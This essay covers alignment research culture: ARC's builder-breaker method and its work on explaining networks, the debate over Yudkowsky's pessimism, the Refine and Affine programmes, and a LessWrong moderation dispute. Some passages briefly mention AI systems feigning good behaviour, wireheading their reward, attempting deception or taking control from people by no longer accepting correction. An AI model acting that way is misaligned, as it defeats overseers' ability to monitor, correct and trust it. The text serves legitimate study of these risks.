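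Real critics are not independent, since they read the same posts and one another's comments. If all ten always made the same judgement, they would do no better than one critic, letting through 90% of sound plans and catching only 30% of unsound ones. A second objection adds information only if the second critic reached it independently of the first.

The illustration also leaves out replies, which ARC allows in step 5. Suppose the programmer can rebut half of the mistaken objections. Each critic's chance of defeating a sound plan with a mistaken objection then falls from 10% to 5%, and under the single veto a sound plan survives all ten critics with probability 0.95¹⁰, about 60%. The critics still catch as many unsound plans as before, as long as she can't persuade them to dismiss a real flaw.

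### Cooperative and comparative versions

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who entered ARC's contest, prefers to treat the game as cooperative. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he argues that builder and breaker both want a plan that avoids catastrophe, but each is mainly responsible for preventing a different error. In terms of the table, the breaker tries to stop people from pursuing unsound ideas, and the builder tries to stop them from dropping sound ones.

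Demski therefore wants objections to be useful to the builder. A good counterexample shows a flaw in a proposal's central idea and rules out as many similar proposals as possible. MIRI's Nate Soares attempted roughly this in 2022, when he criticised many researchers' plans together. If the breaker can raise only a fiddly technical point, that is encouraging, because it usually means the informal plan looked plausible enough to examine in detail.

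Demski also warns against mistaking a breaker's stories for predictions. A newcomer who reads the literature might think researchers are confident that AI systems will *wirehead*, or seize control of their own reward signal. He says the point is only that rewards cannot rule this out. If someone proposed a plan that relied on wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if the AI doesn't do it.

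Demski allows a builder to claim only that a plan will probably work, as long as the builder states the assumptions that make each counterexample unlikely. The breaker can reply that one unlikely counterexample suggests many more like it. If a plan had 20 independent ways to fail, each with a 2% chance, it would fail about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%).

A commenter on Demski's post thought that the game still leads people to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The commenter's example was an AI that first learns by imitation and then gets rewards for approaching a diamond. It might come to value either diamonds or whatever earns rewards. A breaker tends to conclude that simple reward training won't work. The commenter would rather ask which training settings lead to which result, and thought that experiments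 with existing systems could remove much of the uncertainty.

Demski answered that the builder is free to make that argument. He compared the game to searching a tree of possibilities, where people who get stuck on one branch should return to others they had marked as unpromising. But he granted that people may treat counterexamples as decisive and forget to go back. This is probably more serious on a forum, where people stop replying to a thread after a few days and nobody has the job of reopening it.

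He added that it is sometimes right to choose the plan with the highest expected value on current guesses, and sometimes right to wait for a much better-argued one. Choosing by expected value means comparing a plan with the best alternative. A plan with a 30% chance of success looks bad under the worst-case standard, but it is worth choosing over an alternative that has a 20% chance and would take the same resources and achieve as much. An objection that applies equally to every plan, as several of the programmer's did, doesn't affect this comparison. It does matter when someone proposes to rely on the chosen plan, since even the best plan available may be too dangerous to use.

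### ARC's work since the report

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either solving ELK or clearly understanding why it is hard. ARC was still looking for a solution in 2025, when David Matolcsi published *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He had worked at ARC as a theoretical researcher from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical.

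By then, ARC was trying to find mathematical explanations of why neural networks behave as they do. Its researchers believe that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation not much longer than the statement itself. Because neural networks are mathematical objects, the researchers hope a program can build up an explanation of a network's behaviour during training. People couldn't read this explanation, but other programs could use it to estimate the chance of a rare disaster, or to detect that the camera shows a diamond for a different reason than usual.

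Matolcsi's biggest worry is that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. If the program can treat that as a brute fact, it might also treat "the model behaves nicely when asked" as one, and miss an AI that is only pretending. If it has to look for deeper explanations everywhere, it could use up its computing budget on things the network never learned. For example, a network might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two, and the program could waste computation rediscovering gravity.

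He gives the full plan a chance of about 0%, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%. His figure is hard to take literally, because he explains in a footnote that, with stakes this high, he would have been obliged to keep working there if he had put it any higher. He also thinks there is a decent chance that the research will produce some useful practical technique.

Few critics could know the plan better than Matolcsi, and ARC supported him in writing the posts. Yet he never fully understood how Christiano and Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2021 report, thought about it. He concludes in *If you don't believe in your work, consider looking for other options* that either the direction is fundamentally unsound or he still misunderstood some of the basics after more than a year. If a full-time researcher can't grasp an agenda in a year, outside breakers have little chance of testing it.

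One ARC researcher at first replied that some useful goals might not depend on solving the problem of brute facts. After discussing it with others, they conceded that Matolcsi was basically right, because any realistic application would have to deal with it. In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything that is pure computation, such as how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen. It would accept brute facts only about data from the outside world. The researcher wrote that these answers were bolder and easier to prove wrong, so ARC should succeed or fail faster. Matolcsi said he no longer followed the work closely enough to engage.

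This exchange went much as the 2021 rules prescribe, except that it took about a year. A breaker described a failure, and the builders conceded part of it and revised the plan without abandoning it.

ARC also has a technical result, which an ARC researcher describes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written about 15 months after the agenda began to change quickly. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. ARC conjectures that for every type of network, some method that works from the network's weights does at least as well, on average over random networks of that type. ARC has such a method for one simple type. It estimates the average of *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) over normally distributed inputs *x* by using the weights *θ* to calculate how the distribution of values changes from one layer to the next. Reaching a chosen error *ε*, averaged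 over networks, takes less computation this way than by sampling. ARC hopes to use methods like this to estimate the risk of catastrophes too rare to show up in tests.

ARC has since launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest to improve on its algorithms. Cryptographers have long used public contests too. Entrants in ARC's contest can succeed by getting better estimates, which is a much clearer target than finding a proposal that survives every plausible story of how it could fail.

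But networks with random weights haven't learned anything, and the danger comes from what a network learns. The same researcher says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use learned structure to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC has mostly postponed work on detecting when a model does well for the wrong reasons, and the researcher doubts that anyone there can explain in detail how such detection would work.

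In 2022, ARC rejected some proposals because of a counterexample in which training produces a human simulator so scrambled that no inspection could recognise it. Similar scrambling could also make analysing a finished network hopeless, so ARC now plans to watch training and record structure as it forms.

Christiano, now ARC's executive director, puts its chance of success closer to 10% than 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026). Rob Wiblin, who introduces Christiano's lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), calls the work a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods completely fail.

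ARC counts an algorithm as a solution only if it survives every plausible story about how it could fail. ARC evidently doesn't choose its research by this worst-case standard, since it will spend years on an agenda that will probably fail. By the formula in the first section, a 10% chance of success justifies pursuing an agenda if success would gain more than nine times what failure would lose.

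## How pessimism deters people from trying

Unlike ARC's researchers, many people would never start a project they expected to fail. In 2021 and 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing had brought many researchers into the field, argued publicly that nearly everyone's alignment work was failing. People then disputed both whether he was right and how such statements affect those who might otherwise have tried something.

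### The 2021 conversation

*Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (MIRI, 2021) is an edited chat between Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and a group of mostly anonymous invitees. They discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he were dictator, Yudkowsky said he didn't know. He said the situation looked "incredibly grim" and he saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought people could at best prepare for a "miracle", by which he meant some hopeful fact that his picture of the problem had missed.

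Another participant asked about the growth of the safety community. Yudkowsky thought almost everybody was turning away from the hard problems and picking projects they knew would succeed and lead to a paper. He made a few exceptions. He thought Paul Christiano had real ideas, though all of them were wrong, and that Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, was doing something important that would arrive too late. He saw the rest as a "vast desert" of work that seemed to him "mostly fake or pointless or predictable", and he expected more money to produce more of it. A participant objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky suspected they agreed about small problems but disagreed about how many decades were left.

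Yudkowsky says in his preface that Andrew Critch, another researcher, reminded him that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because people who think AI developers can't coordinate won't try to. Yudkowsky accepted this and softened what he had said about coordination, but he added no similar note about research.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who mentored newcomers, wrote in a long comment he labelled a rant that newcomers who went to the field's founder for guidance would come away thinking nobody was doing valuable work. Three people he had mentored could think well about alignment, but he had to talk each of them out of believing they needed very advanced mathematics first. He also complained that dismissing the whole field doesn't help individual researchers fix specific flaws.

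Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Shimi had misread the claim. He said Yudkowsky thought all the work so far, including MIRI's, was far too little for the task, and wasn't ranking MIRI's approach above others. Shimi listed five promising lines of research, and Yudkowsky had praised, or MIRI was paying, the people behind four of them. The two sides mostly agreed about which work was relatively good but disagreed about whether any of it would be enough. Bensinger added that people should be free to call their own field unhealthy, since pressure to keep quiet about it is one reason sciences go wrong.

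Other commenters argued by analogy. One said that if you are trying to build a bridge to the Moon, determination is wasted and stronger steel won't help. Another imagined a man who has studied his genes and concluded that exercise can't make him stronger, and suggested that he go to the gym for a month anyway. We already know from physics that the bridge is impossible, but the man could easily test his conclusion by going to the gym. No one in the thread gave an argument against current alignment methods as strong as the physical argument against the bridge.

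Shimi later apologised for his tone. He had read "fake" as an accusation of conscious pretence, and he thought his aggression had made it harder for MIRI to share its reasoning. Someone else worried about the apology, arguing that Yudkowsky's own writing often lowers the standing of people who disagree with him.

The conversation also prompted people to try. Five days after it appeared, Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, published *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* ("prosaic AI" is AI built with roughly today's methods). Within three weeks there was also a *Solve Corrigibility Week*, named after the problem of making an AI accept correction. MIRI went on to publish a series of debates with its critics, which ended in early 2022 with *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* and an open invitation to ask the participants questions.

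### Four posts in 2022

For April Fool's Day 2022, Yudkowsky posted *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. The title and one of the post's answers were jokes, as Bensinger explained in a comment that Yudkowsky approved, but the rest was serious. According to a reply called *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the post argues that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and no one has a plausible strategy, and that people should try to raise the log odds of survival by aiming to "die with dignity".

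If the probability of survival is *p*, the log odds are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On this scale, going from 0.01% to 0.02% is about as large an increase as going from 10% to 18%, because both roughly double the odds. If you know how each option would change *p*, the best option is the same on either scale, but the log scale makes a tiny improvement look like progress, which might help someone who would otherwise see no point in working.

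The framing didn't help everyone. The reply's author found it depressing and preferred a card player's maxim: assume the cards you need will come, and play accordingly. One reader said the post had brought them to tears and asked how to cope with it. Bensinger himself wrote that he wouldn't recommend the framing to everyone doing good work.

Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (June 2022) lists 43 reasons to expect AGI to be lethal. Much of the list rests on the idea of a "first critical try". Researchers can learn from the failures of weak systems, but they won't get to try again after a serious failure of a system that can kill everyone. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that alignment is impossible. He guesses that people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but he thinks they lack the time and retries to find out what it would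 contain.

Christiano answered two weeks later with a list of agreements and disagreements. He agreed that AI systems might well permanently take control from humanity, that dangerous systems could arrive soon and without a warning that convinces everyone, and that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties. But he thought Yudkowsky underrated what people can learn from attempts where failure isn't catastrophic. For example, AI systems will probably attempt deception before they are good at it, which would give researchers a chance to study it. He also accused Yudkowsky of moving from "this approach doesn't obviously work" to "this approach is doomed". There are many possible approaches and only one has to work, so a confident pessimist has to rule out every approach researchers might come up with in the remaining years, perhaps with help from AI.

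Nate Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* followed in July. For Soares, the hardest part is that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour does. Suppose training in a safe setting teaches an AI both to solve problems and to leave people in control. As it becomes far more capable, it can still solve problems in settings that nobody trained it for, but it may stop leaving people in control because that habit only fitted the old settings. Soares reviewed several researchers' plans and argued that nearly all of them don't address this problem. His criticism is much easier to use than the remark about a desert, because a researcher on his list could answer that the plan does deal with the problem, or that the problem isn't real, or could change the plan.

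### The exchange under Christiano's reply

A mathematics graduate student moving into alignment commented that he had privately written a list of disagreements with *AGI ruin*, and that much of it matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why he had kept it private, and whether people were afraid to disagree until Christiano did.

One commenter argued that when a respected leader writes a long, angry post saying that other people's attempts are useless and that he is tired of criticising their plans, people "stop proposing action plans". They keep quiet even when they think they have a solution, because they don't want to add noise or look stupid. Another reader said that they would never post their own questions on LessWrong, and that the site had grown more hostile since "Death with Dignity".

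The student then gave his reasons in order of importance:

1. Turning private notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of work.
2. He was new and worried about his reputation.
3. He expected, correctly, that someone better known would write a better rebuttal.
4. He was generally anxious about posting his thoughts.
5. He was angry about the list and thought it would show.

None of his five reasons for not publishing his disagreement was a belief that alignment is hopeless, and he was going into alignment research anyway. The exchange is decent evidence that Yudkowsky's manner kept some people from answering him in public. It is weaker evidence that his pessimism kept people from doing research, since those who gave up research would mostly not have been reading the thread.

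Some readers reacted the other way. One had expected *AGI ruin* to contain new obstacles, found none, and came away thinking alignment was easier than they had believed. This reader advised treating "everyone's ideas are awful" as one more claim to check. A critic replied that people do care about social pressure, so telling them to ignore it won't work. Another commenter said they would prefer Yudkowsky to judge their plan, because someone so blunt is obviously not trying to please anyone.

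### The decision to attempt something

The dispute is easier to follow if we apply the first section's weighing of gains and losses to one person's choice. Now *p* and *V* are that person's own estimates, and *c* is what the attempt costs them whether or not it succeeds. They go ahead if

*pV* > *c*

The programmer from the first section expects to spend 150 hours testing a piece of her plan. Suppose she values success at 10,000 hours of her time. She estimates a 2% chance of success, which makes the attempt worth 200 hours to her, so she decides to go ahead. Then she reads *AGI ruin* and lowers her estimate to 1%. The attempt is now worth 100 hours, so she drops it. Nobody could tell 1% from 2% from the evidence on a plan like hers, so a small shift in mood can determine whether she tries.

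Pessimism can also change the other two terms. *V* falls if she believes some careless company will end the world even if her method works. Yudkowsky said roughly this about AGI spreading to more and more developers. Her *c* rises if the subject distresses her or if she expects readers to think her a fool. The graduate student's reasons for not posting were almost all about *c*, so better odds wouldn't have persuaded him.

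A person can be very pessimistic and still try. If the value of success, *V*, includes the lives of everyone on Earth, even a tiny probability of success, *p*, is enough to justify trying. This is why David Matolcsi felt he could leave ARC only if he put its chance of success at about zero. Pessimism is more likely to deter people who weigh a project as they would any other career choice.

Each person who drops out may be making a sensible decision, and the field can still lose badly. Suppose 100 people would each make an attempt with a 2% chance of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

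1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If pessimism puts off 70 of them, the chance is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

All 70 were right to think that they would probably fail. Together, their leaving cut the field's chance of success nearly in half.

### When every plan hits the same obstacle

Pessimists reject the assumption that alignment plans fail independently. If Soares is right, most plans fail for the same reason, and a hundred plans that don't address it are not much better than ten.

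A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that, with some probability, a shared obstacle defeats every plan of the current kind, and that otherwise the plans succeed or fail independently. In each column below, the average attempt still has a 2% chance of success.

| Number of attempts | No shared obstacle | 50% chance of a shared obstacle | 90% chance of a shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
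| 10 | 18% | 17% | 9% |
| 30 | 45% | 35% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% | 10% |

In the last column, a plan has a 20% chance of working if the obstacle isn't there, which is the case in one world in ten. In that world, 30 attempts are almost certain to produce a success, and the next 70 add almost nothing. Someone who believes those numbers can reasonably think that discouraging a lot of ordinary attempts loses little.

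But even in that column the first ten attempts are well worth making. They capture nearly all of the available chance of success, and the field can learn from them if they fail. Ten failures would raise the probability of a shared obstacle from 90% to about 99%, which would be a good reason to look for a different kind of plan. But the field can learn this only if researchers can see that a plan has failed. In his argument about the first critical try, Yudkowsky says they can't see the most important failures in advance, because those won't show up in systems weak enough to be safe. Christiano expects many of them to show up early. The value of another attempt depends more on which of them is right than on the headline odds.

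Both sides have reason to want a variety of attempts. If the obstacle is real, new attempts are worth adding only if they avoid it, and people who learned the subject from the same few mentors are unlikely to come up with such attempts.

### Refine

Shimi tried to produce that variety. In the summer of 2022, after moving to the AI safety company Conjecture, he started Refine, a three-month programme for people who might develop their own research agendas. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) describes three obstacles he saw. Existing programmes trained newcomers under established researchers, who passed on their way of seeing the problem along with their knowledge. Newcomers also wrongly believed that they had to read all the earlier literature or master mathematics, philosophy and machine learning before they could start. Finally, newcomers working alone got almost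 no feedback, and even established researchers received little on the Alignment Forum, according to Shimi.

This last point doesn't fit the complaint that newcomers are overwhelmed by objections. Perhaps a bold plan for solving everything draws ten replies while a careful piece of theory draws none.

The programme took five people. They spent two weeks on the history of science and the nature of the alignment problem, then ten weeks proposing ideas, discussing them with Shimi and writing them up. If an idea turned out to be a dead end, the participant wrote down what they had learned and began another. Shimi thought constant judgement was harmful, so he planned to evaluate people only when he selected them and after the programme. The reading list still included pessimistic arguments, such as Soares's on how an AI's abilities might outrun its alignment.

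In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi (2022) scored the programme 0 out of 5 on his goal of producing researchers with radically different agendas. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were close to established approaches. One was still developing an agenda, one had found an opportunity in field-building, and one wanted to learn more first. The group had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme. Shimi took praise from outside researchers as especially strong evidence because of what he called the "base negativity of the field".

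He blamed himself for not pursuing his goal hard enough. He had advertised on the usual EA and rationalist sites, which made a linguist or a sociologist very unlikely to apply. Although he had objected most loudly to Yudkowsky's dismissals, and had then set up a program to shield people from them, he also wished that the participants had begun by finding as many flaws as possible in existing models of alignment.

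Shimi decided against a second cohort because doing it properly would have taken more effort, MATS was already training many new researchers, and he thought his own research on how to approach alignment was more neglected than field-building. A cohort of five with no comparison group can't show whether sheltering newcomers works, but the result suggests that encouragement alone won't produce new kinds of plan if everyone has a similar background.

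### Affine

In 2026 a month-long seminar called Affine tried something similar with thirty participants. Its organisers worried more about the pressure for quick, easily judged results than about harsh comments. They thought this pressure pushes newcomers with a talent for foundational questions towards easier ones. Participants were to study the whole problem without having to produce anything, and to learn mostly by teaching one another.

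At first, the participants kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted so they could deliver it. It helped to tell them outright that they were there to work on ambitious theory, not on anything they could make much headway on in a month. Some of them did governance or communication work and had no plans to become researchers. The organisers initially saw this as a selection mistake, but those participants found the month so useful that the organisers now want to invite more people like them.

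A month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at 9.1 out of 10, and its effect on their understanding of the problem at 8.6. These are the opinions of people who chose to spend a month there. Affine deliberately set no target for research, so it can't have a result like Refine's 0 out of 5, and it will take years to learn whether it produced any new approach. Future seminars will start with the hard problems and include practice in the builder-breaker method, so the organisers evidently don't think newcomers need protection from bad news.

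### Whether pessimism is true and whether voicing it deters

Whether Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment has driven away useful people is a separate question from whether he is right about the odds. The odds depend on AI systems and how much time is left, while the deterrent effect depends on how people respond to hearing that alignment is nearly hopeless.

Researchers still disagree about the odds. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope disputed Yudkowsky's case at length. He answered one worry by suggesting that developers simply not reward AIs for bad actions, and a reader asked what would happen if somebody did. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, who had moved to Anthropic, wrote that current models are mostly quite well aligned. He remained very worried because he thought the hard parts were still to come, such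 as supervising systems whose work people can't check. Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, was more hopeful in a January 2026 post, *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable*. Affine's organisers think the field can't yet even state its core problems properly. Hubinger and Leike work for the same company and have seen much the same models, so they probably disagree about how far good behaviour in today's systems will carry over to stronger ones, a question Soares raised in 2022.

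MIRI is the best-documented case of deterrence. Its leaders concluded in 2020 that the research push they began in 2017 had "largely failed", according to a later MIRI strategy update. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) reported that it had become increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time and had made public communication and policy its new top priority, though it still supported some technical research. MIRI lowered its estimate of *p* because of its own results, not because commenters discouraged it, and an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development began to seem more promising. If the estimate was right, MIRI's pessimism led it to make a good decision.

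The evidence about individuals is only anecdotal. Shimi's three mentees, the silent readers under Christiano's post and *Part 2* all describe some deterrent effect, while the replies of November 2021 show that the same statements spurred other people to work. Nobody has compared how many projects people started before and after these posts, and the field was growing so fast that a simple count wouldn't isolate their effect.

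Asking pessimists to keep quiet would be a poor remedy, because people who choose a career without knowing the odds may waste years. But the wording of a warning affects whom it deters. A warning that names the obstacle, as Soares's did, should mainly stop the plans that run into it. Calling work "mostly fake or pointless" also discourages people with unusual plans that might get around the obstacle, and by the pessimists' own account, the field most needs to keep those people.

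## What critical comments cost authors on LessWrong

A person can believe that their work might succeed and still stop posting about it because answering the comments is too draining. The best-documented dispute about this concerns Said Achmiz. LessWrong's head administrator, Oliver Habryka, banned him for three years on 22 August 2025. Achmiz had written more than 4,500 comments on the site since 2010 and had helped build GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. The moderators objected to how he questioned authors and to what happened when they tried to answer.

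He hardly ever commented on anything related to AI, according to one participant in the later debate. His case is therefore better evidence of how a comment thread can wear an author down than of how often this happens to alignment researchers.

Habryka explained the ban in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*. He had spent around a hundred hours almost every year for seven years trying to get Achmiz to comment differently. When he asked people what LessWrong was like, more than half the time they said either that the site forces you to get your arguments together, or that you put a ton of effort into a post and commenters then tear apart some random point that your argument doesn't depend on. Habryka thinks both descriptions are right, and says Achmiz's comments had often helped form both impressions.

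### How a thread wears an author down

Habryka breaks a typical bad thread into steps. Applied to the programmer with the plan for an AI that only makes suggestions, it would go roughly like this:

1. A critic asks a short question, such as what she means by a "good" suggestion. It looks innocent, but she will seem careless if she doesn't answer.
2. She writes a long explanation.
3. The critic dismisses it as insufficient or confused, or says it proves his point.
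4. She tries to clarify. He implies that her failure to answer properly confirms whatever he suspected.
5. Another reader asks by what standard he is judging her. He denies judging anyone and says he is only discussing the content.
6. She tries a little longer, then gives up, feeling that a lot of people on LessWrong hate her. She probably doesn't post again.

Sometimes somebody also complains to the moderators. The programmer's post may then get more than a hundred comments about the critic's behaviour and whether LessWrong should ever ban anyone, and she feels guilty about that too.

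A critic risks little. He doesn't have to defend a claim of his own, and nobody thinks less of him if he leaves the discussion halfway through. Habryka contrasts this with a university seminar, where someone who kept asking weak questions would lose the other attendees' respect, and where people could usually tell from the tone of voice whether a question was curious or hostile. A forum's audience keeps changing, and few readers remember how a commenter behaved in earlier threads.

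Habryka thinks votes make this worse. The opening question usually gets upvotes, because readers rarely downvote questions. Fewer people vote on each further reply, and he believes that by about three levels down, nearly all the votes come from moderators and a very small group of active users who take a strong interest in Achmiz's comments. Their votes also carry more weight than a newcomer's. If the moderators don't vote, those users upvote the critic's replies and downvote the author's. The author can't see who voted, so she takes the scores as the opinion of the whole site.

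Habryka admits he doesn't look at the voting data and isn't confident about this. But a quarrel under his own post shows how few votes can distort a comment's score. One of Achmiz's comments there stood at −18, and another user took that as some indication of what LessWrong readers thought. Achmiz replied that two moderators had each downvoted it by 10 points. If so, two people accounted for the entire negative score, and in this case the distortion hurt the critic.

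### The effort ratio

The *effort ratio* of a critical comment is the time needed to answer it divided by the time needed to write it. Habryka's best guess is that the ratio is usually about 5 if the answer has to be good enough for most readers to accept.

If an author gets *n* critical comments that took *t* minutes each to write, and the effort ratio is *r*, answering them all takes *r* × *n* × *t* minutes. Suppose 20 people each spend ten minutes on a comment. Together they have spent 200 minutes, a little over three hours. The author needs

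5 × 20 × 10 = 1,000 minutes

or nearly seventeen hours. Each critic has given up ten minutes and has no particular reason to notice the total.

Habryka worries that a hostile critic could exploit the ratio, though he doesn't think it is a problem among people who trust one another and reciprocate. He compares such exploitation to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a website by sending it more requests than it can handle. The critic's attack works about equally well on good posts and bad ones.

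Nobody timed any comments to get the figure of 5, and the ratio of the author's time to the commenter's must vary a lot. Typing "Examples?" takes a few seconds, while finding good examples might take an hour, which makes the ratio several hundred. A critique that took an afternoon to write might need only a two-minute reply conceding the point, which puts the ratio far below 1.

Zack Davis, a friend of Achmiz who has written over 100 LessWrong posts, argues against this reasoning in the 18,000-word *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026). He calls effort ratios "logically irrelevant" because checking work is usually easier than producing it, so most useful questions take less time to ask than to answer. In his view, an honest author should be glad of the free checking and can downvote a question that isn't worth answering.

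The programmer's case partly supports him. She expects to spend 150 hours testing a piece of her plan. If she takes 50 minutes to answer a ten-minute comment, the time is worth it if the comment has more than about a 1 in 180 chance of saving her those 150 hours. Many ordinary objections would have a better chance than that. But she could get most of the benefit by reading the comment and thinking about it for a few minutes. She spends the rest of the 50 minutes writing a public answer, either for other readers or to protect her reputation. The effort ratio therefore matters most when authors feel they have to answer publicly.

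Habryka says that Achmiz made authors feel obliged to respond to comments. In 2020 Achmiz wrote that there is "always an obligation" to respond to simple requests for definitions or examples, and that an author who doesn't should be "interpreted as ignorant". Moderators and authors disagreed with him in that thread, but most people who post on LessWrong will never read it.

Davis thinks this quotation is misleading on its own. Later the same day, Achmiz explained that the answer didn't have to come from the author or appear as a reply. In 2023, Achmiz told people who thought one of his comments was bad to "by all means downvote and ignore" it. Davis also argues that no rule can stop readers from treating silence as evidence that the author has no answer.

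That is true, but how much readers can learn from the silence depends on how many questions the programmer gets. If she gets two and ignores one, readers may reasonably wonder why. If she gets 20, and answering them would take 17 hours, she will leave most unanswered even if she could answer them all.

### The sneer attractor and the LinkedIn attractor

Habryka fears two "attractors", his word for states that online communities tend to slide into. In the *sneer attractor*, people bond by mocking others. They avoid saying exactly what is wrong with the target, so each reader fills in a different complaint and everyone seems to agree. The vagueness doesn't hurt them because they aren't trying to build anything together. If LessWrong went this way, he would expect fewer people to risk posting new ideas and fewer readers to come looking for them, until the site died.

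The opposite failure is the *LinkedIn attractor*, in which members praise one another and keep their disputes private because they all benefit when nobody damages anybody's reputation. This harms outsiders, who can no longer find out whose work is good. In Habryka's example, someone wants to run a trial to find out which doctors at a hospital are most effective, and the doctors band together and refuse to take part.

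He agrees that Achmiz helped protect LessWrong from the LinkedIn attractor, but banned him because he thought Achmiz was pushing the site towards the sneer attractor.

He cites a 2018 comment on a post by Benjamin Hoffman as an example of Achmiz at his worst. Hoffman had complained that what schools teach is unconnected to how students get by in their own lives, and also that it doesn't resemble the skills in time-travel or Robinson Crusoe stories. Achmiz put the two passages side by side and added only "Hm." When people asked, he explained that fantasy stories are a poor guide to practical skill.

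Davis replies that someone who explains himself when asked isn't sneering in Habryka's sense. Habryka also wrote that Achmiz had refused to do much "cognitive labor" in the rest of the thread. Achmiz counted over a dozen further comments there, totaling almost 6,000 words, in which he explained his reasoning. At the time, Habryka had publicly called one of them "a great comment". But in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?*, Hoffman (2025) published a private chat from 2018 in which Habryka told him that he had liked only that comment and would have preferred Achmiz not to comment at all. Habryka evidently had a low opinion of the thread in 2018, but he exaggerated when he described it in 2025.

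It is also hard to tell from the moderators' accounts how much danger the site was in. Habryka says Achmiz's commenting had a real chance of killing LessWrong if moderators hadn't limited the damage. But in 2023 another moderator, Raymond Arnold, wrote that the site had become more stable since 2018, and Achmiz had been commenting for most of that time. The moderators' hundreds of hours of work may have prevented the harm, or there may have been less harm to prevent.

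Part of Habryka's case is that Achmiz was hostile in a way he could always deny. He thinks moderators should punish this more severely than open hostility because they catch it less often. If an offence is worth *X* to the offender and moderators catch it with probability *p*, a punishment of size *P* deters only if

*pP* > *X*

so an offence they catch one time in ten needs a punishment more than ten times as large as the gain. This is a standard argument in the economics of crime. But when guilt is hard to establish, moderators will also make more mistakes, and people who were only curious will get the larger punishment too.

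Davis gives an ambiguous example. An author mentioned having heard of "some really awful real-world cases", and Achmiz asked whether the author could cite some. Achmiz may well have suspected that the author had none. Davis doesn't see what else Achmiz could have done, since saying "I think you're bluffing" would have been ruder and might have been false.

### Whether the criticisms were right

Davis mainly objects that Habryka hardly discusses whether Achmiz was right. He argues that the two descriptions of LessWrong can't be separated, because a forum can force people to improve their arguments only if commenters point out whatever is wrong with a post. He includes errors that don't affect the conclusion, since somebody might believe them. "We're not going to run out of paper", he writes. He also points out that the unhappy authors in Habryka's summary don't say the commenters were mistaken.

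The thread under Hoffman's post included a dispute about cider. Hoffman thought his explanation of yeast would let readers make hard cider from apples. Achmiz cited instructions as evidence that simple methods give poor results. Habryka lists this comment as an example of insinuating that the author has failed to respond properly. Davis answers that you can't tell whether the comment was unfair without asking whether Hoffman's explanation was good enough to make cider with, which Habryka doesn't do.

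Davis is right that this matters, but even a correct criticism can take up more of an author's attention than it is worth, and attention is limited even if space on LessWrong is not. Looking back at the thread, Hoffman noticed a pretty good comment by somebody else and thought Achmiz might have distracted him from it. In the 2018 chat, Hoffman had said he would delete any comment by Achmiz that annoyed him, because working out how to read them charitably took "a ridiculous amount of time". In 2025 he still found Achmiz annoying and thought his demands for rigour showed no sense of proportion. But he also thought that people who make stupid comments nobody minds are far more numerous and do far more damage to the site's thinking than Achmiz does.

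Vaniver, another of the people responsible for LessWrong, argued in a reply to Davis that Davis and Achmiz treat some effects of criticism as harmless, while he and Habryka think they do real harm and want to decide how much weight the site should give it. This seems to be their main disagreement. Davis believes that the truth matters more than people's feelings and that authors who mind being questioned should learn to mind less, but Vaniver believes that a forum which makes people not want to come back will discover less of the truth. Vaniver thought the case was close, which is partly why it took so long, and he had defended Achmiz in earlier disputes.

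Achmiz replied to the ban in the thread beneath it. Habryka had opened by saying that he had tried to get Achmiz to "understand and learn" how to be a good commenter. Achmiz objected that this assumed Habryka was right and Achmiz had failed to grasp it. He wrote that Habryka could honestly say only that they had argued for years and still disagreed.

Achmiz also answered the comparison with a seminar, where the bad critic keeps asking questions that are easy to answer. He invited readers to look up all the comments in which he had asked for examples and count how often anyone had easily supplied them. He gave no figure, though he clearly expected a low one. The count would be useful, but it wouldn't settle the argument. A question that the author can't easily answer is more likely to point to a gap in the post, and it also takes the author longer to deal with.

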